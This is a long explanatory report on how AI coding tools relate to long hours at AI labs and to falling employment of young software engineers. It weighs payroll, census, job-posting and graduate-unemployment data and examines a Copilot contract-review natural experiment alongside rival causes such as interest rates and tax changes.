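The longest reported hours come from the companies that build AI. In August 2026, TechSpot summarised BBC interviews with current and former employees. Some at OpenAI and Anthropic said that major development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. A former OpenAI "technical employee" had worked at least 70 hours in most weeks before leaving in 2025. Neither company responded to the BBC. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had encouraged other firms to try a four-day week without cutting pay.

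TechSpot attributes the workload partly to the race between AI companies. That competition probably explains more of the workload than the tools do. The former OpenAI employee now works 50 to 60 hours in normal weeks at another AI company, presumably with similar tools. Release dates and strict performance reviews would lengthen hours even at a company where nobody used AI to write code.

A race can also explain why better tools don't shorten the week. Suppose two firms work *h*₁ and *h*₂ hours, AI makes each hour *p* times as productive, and the first firm's chance of releasing its model first equals its share of the total work done:

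**chance = *p h*₁ ÷ (*p h*₁ + *p h*₂) = *h*₁ ÷ (*h*₁ + *h*₂)**

If both firms have the same tools, *p* cancels out, so neither can cut its hours without falling behind, however productive the tools are. More productive tools don't give the firms a reason to work longer, but a more valuable prize for coming first does, and that prize has grown enormously in AI.

Few ordinary software companies face competition this intense, so these hours are a poor guide to what a junior engineer at a bank or retailer should expect. Some of the strain also has little to do with deadlines. Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026, told the BBC that after the company moved computing resources to AI projects, other systems failed more often and engineers worked through the night to fix them.

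### Can a junior refuse a date?

No study seems to have measured whether junior engineers can refuse or renegotiate a deadline. The closest evidence is about reassignment and performance evaluations. A former Meta employee, who may not have been a junior, told the BBC that staff whom the company moved to AI projects "can't say no" unless they were prepared to quit. In the Harness survey, more than half of respondents feared that employers would use data on AI in performance evaluations.

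Juniors have little bargaining power, and they often can't prove that a deadline is unrealistic. They would have to predict how long it will take to check and repair the AI's code, which is hard without experience. One junior in Australia told Gergely that they found AI tools stressful because they couldn't quickly confirm the output and spent a lot of time "triple checking and redoing stuff". The junior was still trying to embrace the tools because the company had asked staff to.

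A deadline based on a senior colleague's speed makes this worse. In the earlier invented example, a junior with an agent needs more than three times as long as a senior. She can work late, submit code she hasn't properly checked, or ask for more time and risk looking slow. A team lead who knows how long juniors take to check code can avoid this problem by setting a later deadline.

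## Has hiring of young engineers fallen?

In US payroll records, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about a fifth between late 2022 and September 2025. Across AI-exposed jobs, the number of young staff fell mainly because employers hired less. However, these records come mostly from large, established firms, and other data give conflicting results on how far the fall extends beyond those firms. Unemployment has risen over the past three years among young workers both with and without degrees, but it did not jump among recent graduates in summer 2026.

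### The payroll study

The most detailed figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms that together have more than 26 million employees. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the firms that appear in a sample of ADP's records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Those firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month.

The researchers sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure. The most exposed fifth includes software developers, accountants, customer service representatives and chief executives. The least exposed fifth includes cleaners, plumbers and forklift drivers.

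Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives

**0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81**

so employment in the exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace. In other words, every 100 young workers in exposed jobs became 89, when matching the growth elsewhere would have made them 110. Only 11 of the missing 21 are an actual fall, and the other 10 are growth that didn't happen.

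By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in data up to July 2025. The headline figures in earlier versions of the study were 13% and 16%, but these came from a model that adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole, so comparing them with the 19% figure exaggerates how fast the gap has grown. The gap has still widened, and young workers' employment in exposed jobs has fallen faster. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*, reports that it shrank by 2.8% in the year to April 2024 and by more than 4% a year after that.

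Employment of 35 to 49-year-olds in the same occupations, the two most exposed fifths, grew by about 10%, so employers still wanted the work done. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. Employment of 22 to 25-year-olds as a whole fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses.

### Software developers

The 19% figure is weak evidence about engineers in particular. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computer occupations, their estimate hardly changed for the most exposed fifth, which also includes young accountants and receptionists.

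Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported at a January conference that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20% between late 2022 and September 2025. This is an actual fall in headcount, so it is much larger than the 11% for exposed jobs in general. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes monthly updates from the same source. In July 2026 it reported large declines in employment among the youngest developers, modest declines in the next-youngest groups, and growth among older developers.

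The modest declines above age 25 may be a delayed effect of the same hiring slump. A graduate who couldn't find an engineering job at 23 in early 2023 was 26 by 2026. If she never found one, she is now missing from the count of employed engineers in the next age group.

### Hiring, departures and pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined whether weaker hiring or more separations explained the gap. They counted a hire when a worker appeared at a firm where she had not been the month before, and a separation when a worker disappeared from a firm. They divided the twelve-month total of each by the headcount a year earlier.

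Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, so departures can't explain the gap. Hiring rates in the two groups were similar in 2022 and then diverged. Raymond and Dillon's result for technical jobs at firms that adopted Copilot, described earlier, was similar.

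The number of engineers in a narrow age group falls quickly when hiring slows. A hypothetical firm has 40 engineers aged 22 to 25, ten of each age. Every year ten turn 26 and ten new 22-year-olds join. If the firm starts hiring only seven a year, it has 31 engineers in this age group after three years, a fall of 22.5%, even though nobody has left the firm. On these assumptions, a fall of about a fifth in young developers would mean that firms had cut junior hiring by nearly 30%.

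The example also suggests that a general hiring slump could explain the wider pattern. Exposed jobs more often need a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, while many cooks and warehouse workers start at 18. A slump would therefore reduce the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs more than in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, because they found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

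Employers do not seem to have cut pay instead. Base salaries followed similar paths in jobs more and less exposed to AI, and starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to exposure. For a while after ChatGPT's release, young developers' salaries grew somewhat faster than those of older developers. This may be because firms stopped hiring mainly in lower-paid junior posts, which would raise the average without giving anyone a raise. The records also exclude bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of an engineer's pay.

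### Jobs where people use AI to automate

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index to see what people use AI for. The index sorts conversations with Anthropic's Claude models by occupation and type of use. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a whole task or keeps pasting in error messages until a program works. It counts as complementary if the user refines a draft with Claude, asks for an explanation or asks Claude to check their work.

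The researchers entered automation, complementary use and total use in the same regression to separate their associations with employment. Each increase of one standard deviation in automation was associated with a fall in employment of about 10 percentage points among workers aged 22 to 25, 3.6 points among those aged 26 to 30 and less than one point among those over 40. Complementary use had no clear association with young workers' employment, but it was associated with a gain of 2.4 points among workers aged 41 to 49. More recent usage data gave similar results.

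The substitution view predicts this age pattern. The pattern is also some of the study's best evidence that AI is involved, since there is no obvious reason for a general downturn to follow the way people use Claude. But the index can't distinguish a senior engineer who gives Claude a ticket that a junior would once have done from a junior getting help with her own ticket. Users of one company's models may also differ from AI users in general.

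Differences between states also suggest that AI has had an effect. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most relative to their workforce, with the smallest fall in the states that use it least. But states with heavy use may well also have larger technology industries, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of AI.

### How much of the gap is really about education?

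In a stricter test, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated the change in young people's employment in each of 608 occupations and compared the fifth most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. They then adjusted for other differences between the occupations. These estimates use data from firms with records going back to January 2018, and the intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

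| Differences allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Controlling for education halves the gap. With all three controls, the estimate is no longer statistically significant. The confidence interval includes both no gap and one as large as the original estimate, so the controls make the result much less certain but don't show that it is wrong. In the larger sample of firms with records since 2021, controlling for education shrinks the gap even more, from 19.3 points to 5.9.

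One interpretation is that education, rather than AI, reduced hiring. For example, young people who studied during the pandemic may have learned less, and employers may have become reluctant to hire them for graduate jobs as a result. Many of those jobs are also highly exposed to AI, so the drop in hiring would look like an effect of AI. In that case, the smaller estimate is better.

Education may instead be the channel through which AI acts. Universities mostly teach codified knowledge, which AI applies well, so AI would do most harm to beginners in jobs that require a degree. If so, controlling for education removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure, much as comparing only equally wet roads would hide the effect of rain on car crashes. The larger estimate, which does not control for education, would then be better.

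The data can't fully separate these explanations, because exposure and education overlap so much. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35% of workers with degrees. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers are graduates, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed and rose in the least exposed, so weaker graduates can't be the whole explanation.

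The results for graduate occupations are more relevant to engineers, most of whom have degrees. In occupations where more than 70% of workers were graduates, young people's employment fell overall, and by similar amounts whether the occupation was more or less exposed to AI. Part of the fall in young engineers' employment may therefore be due to something that affected graduates in general.

### Was the fall under way before ChatGPT?

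Young people's employment in exposed jobs rose and fell sharply before generative AI was in wide use. Relative to employment in the least exposed jobs, it rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, when office staff could work from home and many other people could not work at all. It has since fallen by about 30 points, which reversed the pandemic rise and left it about 17 points below its 2018–19 level.

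Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the boom had reversed by November 2022. If the decline had only been a return to normal, it should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years. This argument is good for exposed occupations as a group but less convincing for software developers, because technology firms had hired heavily in the pandemic and the researchers don't report whether young developers in particular were back to their earlier level by that date. Some of the 20% fall among developers may still be a correction.

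The early part of the decline is also hard to attribute to AI. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a February 2026 update found that, with the fullest set of controls, the declines in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024. The lab says other factors probably drove the earlier declines.

### How typical are these firms?

The main sample includes only firms that stayed with ADP for the whole period, so it leaves out startups, firms that closed and firms that changed payroll provider. Very few of the remaining firms have fewer than ten employees. Surviving firms also tend to grow. Employment in the sample rose by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% across all US payrolls.

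If young engineers moved from large companies to new ones, the sample would show a fall in their employment even if there was none nationally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP still has few very small clients. They also cite evidence that startups built around AI employ fewer and more senior people, which makes it less likely that these firms hired all the young engineers missing from the sample.

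Another weakness is that job titles are missing for about 30% of the workers. The researchers filled many of the gaps with the same person's earlier or later title. In the main results, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 12%. Without the filled-in titles, it still fell, but by 8%, about a third less.

Comparisons within firms have become less certain since the first version of the study. These comparisons measure how the number of young staff in a firm's exposed jobs changed relative to the number in its least exposed jobs, which removes effects common to the whole firm. The relative decline is about 7% for the most exposed fifth of jobs and 11% for the next fifth. The August 2025 version included only larger firms and estimated a decline of about 11% for the most exposed fifth. With the same restriction, the new estimate is 5% and no longer statistically significant,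 though the estimate for the next fifth held up. The researchers attribute the change largely to improvements in how they process the data.

Government surveys provide an outside check, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues only had data up to 2024 from the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual census survey. The table shows how much faster or slower young people's employment grew from 2022 to 2024 in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth.

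| Sector | ACS | ADP sample |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −1.9 points | −13.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −21.3 points | −23.1 points |
| Goods-producing industries | +5.7 points | −3.7 points |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −4.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Education, health and public administration | +24.5 points | −7.4 points |
| Leisure and other services | −1.5 points | −8.0 points |

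Across the whole economy, the ACS gap is small enough to be due to chance. The two sources differ most for schools, hospitals and government, where ADP's data include relatively few young workers. Recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents explain some of the difference, but not most. The 19% shortfall is therefore a poor estimate for the whole country.

The sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, which include software companies and banks. In the ACS, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs in this sector fell by 8% (interval 4% to 12%). This fall is better evidence than the 21-point gap, because the gap also depends on a very uncertain estimate for the least exposed jobs.

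The Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly government survey, is more up to date but reached only 23 to 48 young developers a month, too few to track their employment. If 40 answer in one month and 32 in the next, the number of young developers seems to have fallen by a fifth, and swings of this size are common.

### Government hiring records

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, avoided the problem of small samples by using US Census Bureau employment records to follow workers aged 22 to 24. The records give a worker's industry and state but not her occupation, so Tucker compared industry-state combinations more exposed to AI, such as finance in Ohio, with less exposed ones. In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, hiring of young workers fell soon after ChatGPT's release and stayed low. Tucker found that their employment there fell by 12% over the next ten quarters, after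 statistical adjustment, mainly because hiring dropped.

This supports the Stanford result with data that don't depend on ADP's clients. It is less precise about engineers, because a receptionist at a software company counts as exposed while a programmer at a supermarket chain may not. The speed of the fall is also hard to explain by AI's ability to do the work, because in early 2023 Copilot did little more than complete code as engineers typed.

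Official employment figures for the whole profession depend on who counts as a programmer. IntuitionLabs (2026), citing the magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that employment of US "programmers" fell by 27.5% between 2023 and 2025, while employment of "software developers" fell by only 0.3%. Programmers mostly write code to a specification, while developers also design the software. The difference is consistent with AI replacing well-specified coding first, but employers may also have changed people's job titles. Neither figure separates junior engineers from senior ones.

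### Job postings and employers' own accounts

Job postings appear sooner than employment records, but they are less reliable. IntuitionLabs lists a 7.5% fall in entry-level postings in the year to May 2026, and a one-year fall of 35% in open roles across ten common entry-level job titles. The measured fall therefore depends heavily on which postings are counted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs that they are less serious about filling, which could distort the count. Total software postings can also rise while juniors lose out, as in the Tech Times UK figures mentioned earlier.

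Employers give a much more positive account. The Strada Institute for the Future of Work surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior hiring staff in spring 2026. Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46% said their entry-level hiring rose in 2025 and 13% said it fell, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026).

The survey and the payroll data can both be right, because the survey counts employers while the payroll data count workers. Suppose 46 firms each hire two more juniors than the year before, and 13 larger firms each hire ten fewer. Most of these firms increased their hiring, but together they hired 38 fewer juniors (92 − 130). The survey also covers all kinds of entry-level jobs, including those where the ADP data show growth.

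### Are more graduates out of work?

Recent computer science graduates have above-average unemployment. In 2023, 6.1% of them were unemployed, as were 7.5% of computer engineering graduates (Ngo, *US computer engineering grads face double the unemployment rate*, 2025). In 2024, the rates were 7% and 7.8%, compared with 5.6% for all recent graduates (Ngo, *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*, 2026). Both articles use figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculated from census data on people aged 22 to 27.

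EIG's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* disputes what commentators concluded from the 2023 figures about the value of technical degrees. The one-year increase is small, and anthropology graduates had an even higher unemployment rate in 2024, at 7.9%. The figures also predate the spread of coding agents. They exclude graduates who gave up looking for work or went back to university, and count a computer science graduate who works in a café as employed.

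More recent figures cover graduates of all subjects together. The New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* puts recent graduates' unemployment rate at about 5.7% in the first quarter of 2026. Of those with jobs, 41.5% were underemployed, meaning their work doesn't usually require a degree. That share had fallen slightly.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey to check whether unemployment among recent graduates jumped in June, July and August 2026. A new class was looking for work then, and more employers were using AI than ever before. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and recent graduates did not do significantly worse than older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed raised the rate by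 nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, finds that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young workers both with and without degrees. Work has therefore become harder to find for young people in general, including many who would never have applied for an engineering job.

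A large fall in junior engineering jobs would barely affect these rates. Suppose that 40 out of every 1,000 recent graduates would normally work as software engineers, and that a fifth of those jobs disappear. If half of the eight people affected find other work, unemployment among graduates rises by 0.4 percentage points, which a household survey could easily miss. The four who find other work count as employed, perhaps in one of the less exposed occupations where young people's employment has grown, but they are not gaining experience as engineers.

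## How much of the fall in junior hiring is due to AI?

AI coding tools have probably caused part of the fall in junior hiring, but other causes were already reducing it before the tools spread. The best evidence comes from the dates when large firms reviewed their software contracts. Firms that adopted GitHub Copilot because of a review hired an estimated 40% fewer junior software engineers a year later, though the estimate is imprecise. But hiring also fell by a third at firms that never bought Copilot. Raymond and Dillon calculate that Copilot accounts for between a tenth and a half of the fall in all technical hiring from 2022 to 2024.

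### The rival causes

Five other explanations have serious support. Each predicts something about when hiring should fall, for whom and in which jobs.

| Cause | When hiring should fall | Whose hiring | Which jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | From March 2022, easing after rates peak | Mostly beginners, who pay off late | Jobs at firms that depend on cheap capital |
| End of the pandemic boom | From 2022 until staffing is back to normal | All levels | Mostly technology jobs |
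| US tax change | From the 2022 tax year | All levels | Software development and research |
| Remote work and offshoring | Gradually from 2020 | Mostly beginners | Jobs people can do from anywhere |
| General slowdown in hiring | From 2022 | Mostly people without a job yet | All jobs |
| AI | As the tools spread and improve, mostly after 2023 | Mostly beginners | Jobs made up of tasks AI can do |

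Before the tax change in 2022, US firms could deduct developers' salaries from their taxable profit in the year they paid them. An amendment to Section 174 of the tax code then made them spread the deduction over five years. Under the old rule, a startup that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers would have had no profit to tax. If it could deduct only a fifth of the salaries in the first year, it would owe tax on $800,000 that it had already spent. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, list the change among the possible causes but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs.

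According to Fortune (2026), Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management attributes entry-level workers' trouble to a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, in which employers recruit few people and dismiss few. Such a market makes it harder for anyone without a job to find one, with or without AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations against their payroll data. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changed the gap between young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI, and leaving out technology firms shrank it only slightly. The end of the technology boom and the tax change therefore can't explain the gap among receptionists and accountants. But this test can't rule out either cause for software engineers, because it excludes them. Young engineers may have suffered from both AI and two or three technology-specific shocks.

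Studies disagree about how much of the link between AI exposure and lower junior hiring is due to remote work. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that the link weakens considerably after allowing for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller, but this is weaker evidence about engineers because nearly all of them can work remotely.

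### Did hiring fall too early for AI to be the cause?

Vacancies in AI-exposed jobs began to fall more than six months before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, analysed more than 238 million US job postings from September 2019 to August 2025. Postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest rate rises in four decades, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. Both economists work for Google, which sells AI.

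They also doubt that firms could have replaced juniors so quickly. Nearly half the decline that the Stanford study had so far recorded for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with privacy guarantees for companies, did not go on sale until that August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses in a Census Bureau survey even planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months.

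Frank and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from monthly unemployment insurance claims between 2015 and October 2025. People in occupations exposed to AI usually have a much lower risk of unemployment than other workers. Their risk began rising in early 2022, and by 2023 the difference had disappeared in some quarters. The risk levelled off after ChatGPT's release, but it should have kept rising if AI were the main cause.

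These claims are a weak test for juniors, though. A worker usually needs to have lost a job to claim, so the records miss graduates who were never hired. If firms responded to AI by recruiting fewer beginners without dismissing anyone, claims would stay flat. The records also group all computer and mathematical occupations together.

The researchers therefore also looked at 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 were under-represented among people starting the jobs most exposed to AI, compared with the classes of 2013 to 2020 at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, which suggests a weak market for graduates in general. But the profiles only cover jobs that started by December 2024, so they miss the later period in which the payroll gap kept growing.

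One result in the same study is less favourable to the critics. Before December 2022, graduates whose first job was highly exposed to AI earned more than their peers, but afterwards that premium was about 70% smaller. This is only suggestive, because Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, estimated the salaries with a model based on job titles and employers.

The decline's early start proves that something other than generative AI reduced hiring in 2022, but it doesn't show what caused the later decline, since a different cause could have prolonged it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) largely accept this in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, describing the sharp fall among young software developers as "a consequence of various factors". Their strictest model controls for anything that affected a whole firm in a given month, such as a hiring freeze. In that model, the relative decline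 in AI-exposed jobs becomes clear only in 2024. That timing fits the spread of workplace AI much better than a fall beginning in late 2022 does.

### Interest rates and seniority

Whether interest rates can explain the rest depends on how one measures sensitivity to them. Iscenko and Curto Millet look at industries, and regard information, finance and professional services as especially sensitive to the cost of capital. These industries employ about 38% of workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use estimates of how employment in each occupation responded to past changes in monetary policy. By that measure, AI-exposed jobs are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others, since construction workers are highly sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Young people's employment grew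 more slowly in AI-exposed jobs whether or not those jobs were sensitive to rates.

The Stanford measure predates 2020, mainly reflects goods production, and doesn't distinguish young workers from older ones, as its users acknowledge. It may therefore miss how the interest-rate rises of 2022 affected software firms that had relied on cheap capital.

Frank and colleagues tested interest rates more directly by letting the difference in unemployment risk between AI-exposed and other occupations vary with the Federal Reserve's policy rate. With that adjustment, the period after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing further. But their data contain only one steep rise in rates, so it is hard to separate the effect of rates from that of anything else that grew in 2022 and 2023. Higher rates explain the start of the hiring slump well but its continuation poorly, because the payroll gap kept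 widening until June 2026, long after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

Researchers also dispute whether juniors fared worse than seniors. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022. Researchers at the New York Fed, whom Frank and colleagues cite, found the same. On this view, the payroll figures look worse for the young only because workers keep ageing out of a narrow age group, as in the earlier example of a firm that hires fewer 22-year-olds. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms cut hiring of young workers in exposed occupations by more than this effect would produce. A study of how many people firms actually hired at each level of seniority would avoid the problem, because it would count each new hire once, whatever her age.

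### Why the first firms to buy AI are a poor comparison

Comparing junior hiring at firms that use AI with hiring at firms that don't can be misleading, because firms don't adopt AI at random. Suppose two firms each hire 40 junior engineers a year. One is expanding and would have hired 60 the next year, but it buys an AI tool that cuts its need for juniors by a quarter, so it hires 45. The other isn't growing, doesn't buy the tool and hires 40 again. Comparing the two would make it look as if AI had added five junior hires, even though the tool reduced hiring by 15.

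In Raymond and Dillon's data, the firms that adopted Copilot by June 2025 already had more employees on average before its launch (10,754, compared with 4,218 at the other firms). Their software engineering staff had also grown faster in the previous year, by 15.6% compared with 9.6%.

Selection can also exaggerate the harm, because firms that later adopted AI had recruited unusually fast in the 2021 boom and their hiring had further to fall. Relative to other firms, their technical hiring fell by about 10% after November 2022, but their technical headcount was about 7% higher than before because most of the people they had recruited were still there. AI could therefore appear to reduce or increase jobs at these firms, depending on whether a researcher measures hiring or headcount.

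This helps explain why published results differ even for the same product. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research by Baird and colleagues in which Copilot adoption was associated with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. If growing firms bought Copilot first, this association could appear even if the tool reduced the need for juniors.

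### A natural experiment with contract dates

Raymond and Dillon address this problem by using the timing of firms' contract reviews. All 5,414 firms in their study already used GitHub Enterprise before Copilot launched for large firms in January 2023, and each had a regular contract review with GitHub, usually once a year. Lawyers, security staff and budget holders have to approve new software at such firms, and they already come together for these reviews. A firm with a review in February 2023 therefore had an easy opportunity to consider Copilot months before a firm with a review in November.

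The firms had these dates in their contracts by December 2022, so a manager who wanted to cut junior hiring couldn't have chosen an early date for that reason. The study compares hiring at firms that have reached their first review since the launch with hiring in the same month at firms still waiting for theirs. Early and late firms were closely matched in staffing, earlier hiring and industry, but early firms were larger because GitHub's sales staff had tended to sign the biggest customers early in the year. Allowing for separate trends by firm size barely changed the results for technical hiring as a whole.

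The reviews affected who bought Copilot. Among firms without it, about 4% adopted it in each month before their review, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs.

Hiring began to fall about five months after a review. After twelve months, firms were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers per month than they otherwise would have (95% interval roughly 0.4% to 14%). There was no clear change in separations. The average firm hired about 18 technical workers a month and employed 823, so a shortfall of this size would reduce its technical staff by about 2% in a year. That is too small a change for the study to detect, and a manager might not notice it either.

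### From 7.6% to 29%

The 7.6% is an average over all firms that had a review, including those that had already bought Copilot and those that still refused it. If hiring changed only at the firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, the effect on those firms must have been much larger. Suppose reviews lead 20 of 100 firms to adopt it, and the 100 firms hire 100 fewer people in total. If the other 80 hire as before, the adopters hire an average of five fewer people each, while the average across all 100 firms is one fewer.

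Raymond and Dillon do this calculation in logarithms, using quarterly data. The 7.6% comes from monthly data, so dividing it by 20 points would give a different and less accurate answer. In the fourth quarter after a review, log technical hiring was lower by 0.073 and the probability of having adopted was higher by 0.215:

**−0.073 ÷ 0.215 ≈ −0.340**

Firms that adopted AI because of a review hired about 29% fewer technical workers (e^−0.340 ≈ 0.71). The table converts the published log figures for groups of engineers to percentages in the same way.

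| Quarterly hiring, four quarters after a review | Effect of the review | Effect of adopting Copilot | 95% interval for adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical workers | −7% | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | −10% | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −3% | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +5% | +24% | −22% to +122% |

The intervals are very wide. The interval for junior engineers just includes zero, and the finding of "no detectable change" among experienced engineers is compatible with a large fall or a large rise. The figures of 29% and 40% therefore indicate only the likely direction and rough size of the effect.

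The comparison between jobs is more convincing. Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to score how much of each technical role was coding, from how people described their jobs on LinkedIn before Copilot. Software engineering scored highest at 47%, and design engineering, which is mostly hardware and product design, scored lowest at 5%. After a review, the estimates for junior hiring were negative in all four of the most code-heavy roles and positive in the other four. Experienced hiring showed no such pattern. Relative to experienced hiring, junior hiring fell about 20% further in the code-heavy roles than in the others (interval 10% to 29%). This figure is the effect of merely reaching a review.

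Interest rates or a general hiring freeze don't easily explain this pattern. A firm short of money has no obvious reason to stop hiring junior programmers soon after its GitHub contract comes up for review while still hiring junior security engineers. Workers ageing out of a narrow age group can't explain it either, because the study counts new hires.

Firms also became more selective about experienced engineers. Those they recruited had on average 1.3 more years since their first degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Firms recruited fewer juniors, but the qualifications of those they recruited didn't change. At firms that adopted AI tools because of a review, the share of junior technical hires going into code-heavy roles fell from 72% to an estimated 52%. A graduate might therefore still get into one of these firms, but as an infrastructure or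 security engineer.

### Could the reviews themselves have reduced hiring?

The calculation assumes that a review affects hiring only through Copilot. If firms also set their staffing budgets around the time of a review, the calculation would count the effect of a budget cut as an effect of Copilot. Raymond and Dillon checked whether reviews a year earlier, before Copilot was available, had the same effect and found no significant fall in hiring.

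That check provides limited evidence because it covers only the first two quarters after each review, and the main effect appears in the third and fourth. Later quarters were left out because they would overlap with the period when Copilot was on sale. Two quarters after the earlier reviews, log technical hiring was already 0.033 lower, compared with 0.050 lower after the Copilot reviews, and the estimates are too imprecise to tell the two apart. For junior software engineers, the check's estimate is close to zero, which is more reassuring.

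Accountants provide another comparison because almost all the firms employ them, and a company-wide freeze or the purchase of general office AI should reduce their hiring as well. The estimated effect on accountant hiring was slightly positive and not statistically significant. Together with the differences between technical roles, this makes a general budget cut an unlikely explanation for the fall in junior hiring.

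The firms also didn't seem to replace domestic engineers with engineers in India, the main offshore location. After a review, technical hiring fell by an estimated 6% in India and 3% in the firms' home countries, though the figure for India is too uncertain to mean much. Offshoring may still have reduced junior hiring for other reasons.

### How much of the slowdown does Copilot explain?

At the average firm in the study, technical hires fell from 55.3 a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. This is also a 29% fall, but the match is a coincidence because this figure covers all the firms and all causes. Raymond and Dillon estimate how much of the fall is due to Copilot under three assumptions about how widely their results apply.

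| Assumption | Hires lost per firm per quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| All firms respond as the average firm did to a review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Copilot affected only firms that a review moved to adopt | 3 | 19% |
| Copilot affected every adopter as much as those firms | 8.1 | 51% |

They conclude that the wider contraction accounts for at least half of the fall. In support of this, firms that never adopted Copilot during the study also cut their monthly hiring rate for staff of all kinds, from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024.

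However, 51% isn't a strict upper limit. The firms most eager to adopt may have cut hiring by more or less than those that waited for a review. Some of the remaining fall may also be due to AI, for example if a firm without Copilot stopped recruiting because it expected to need fewer programmers. And the calculation covers all technical staff, so Copilot could account for a larger share of the fall among junior software engineers. If half of firms adopted Copilot and each cut junior software hiring by 40%, that hiring would fall by about 20% overall. Raymond and Dillon don't report the total fall in junior software hiring, which is needed to calculate Copilot's share.

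The results may also not apply to smaller, younger firms. The average firm in the study was 47 years old and had more than 8,000 staff, whereas a startup might use cheaper programming to build more products and hire more people. The estimates leave out firms that would have bought Copilot as soon as they could and firms that refused it throughout.

The results also don't show how many junior jobs the economy lost. Graduates these firms didn't hire may have found engineering work at smaller employers. But firms with Copilot may have taken customers from rivals, which would then have hired fewer people too.

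The employment data also end in June 2025, before large firms widely used coding agents. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Raymond has had a research fellowship from the company. Microsoft benefits from evidence that Copilot saves labour, but probably not from news coverage saying the tool has kept graduates out of work.

### American résumés and Danish registers

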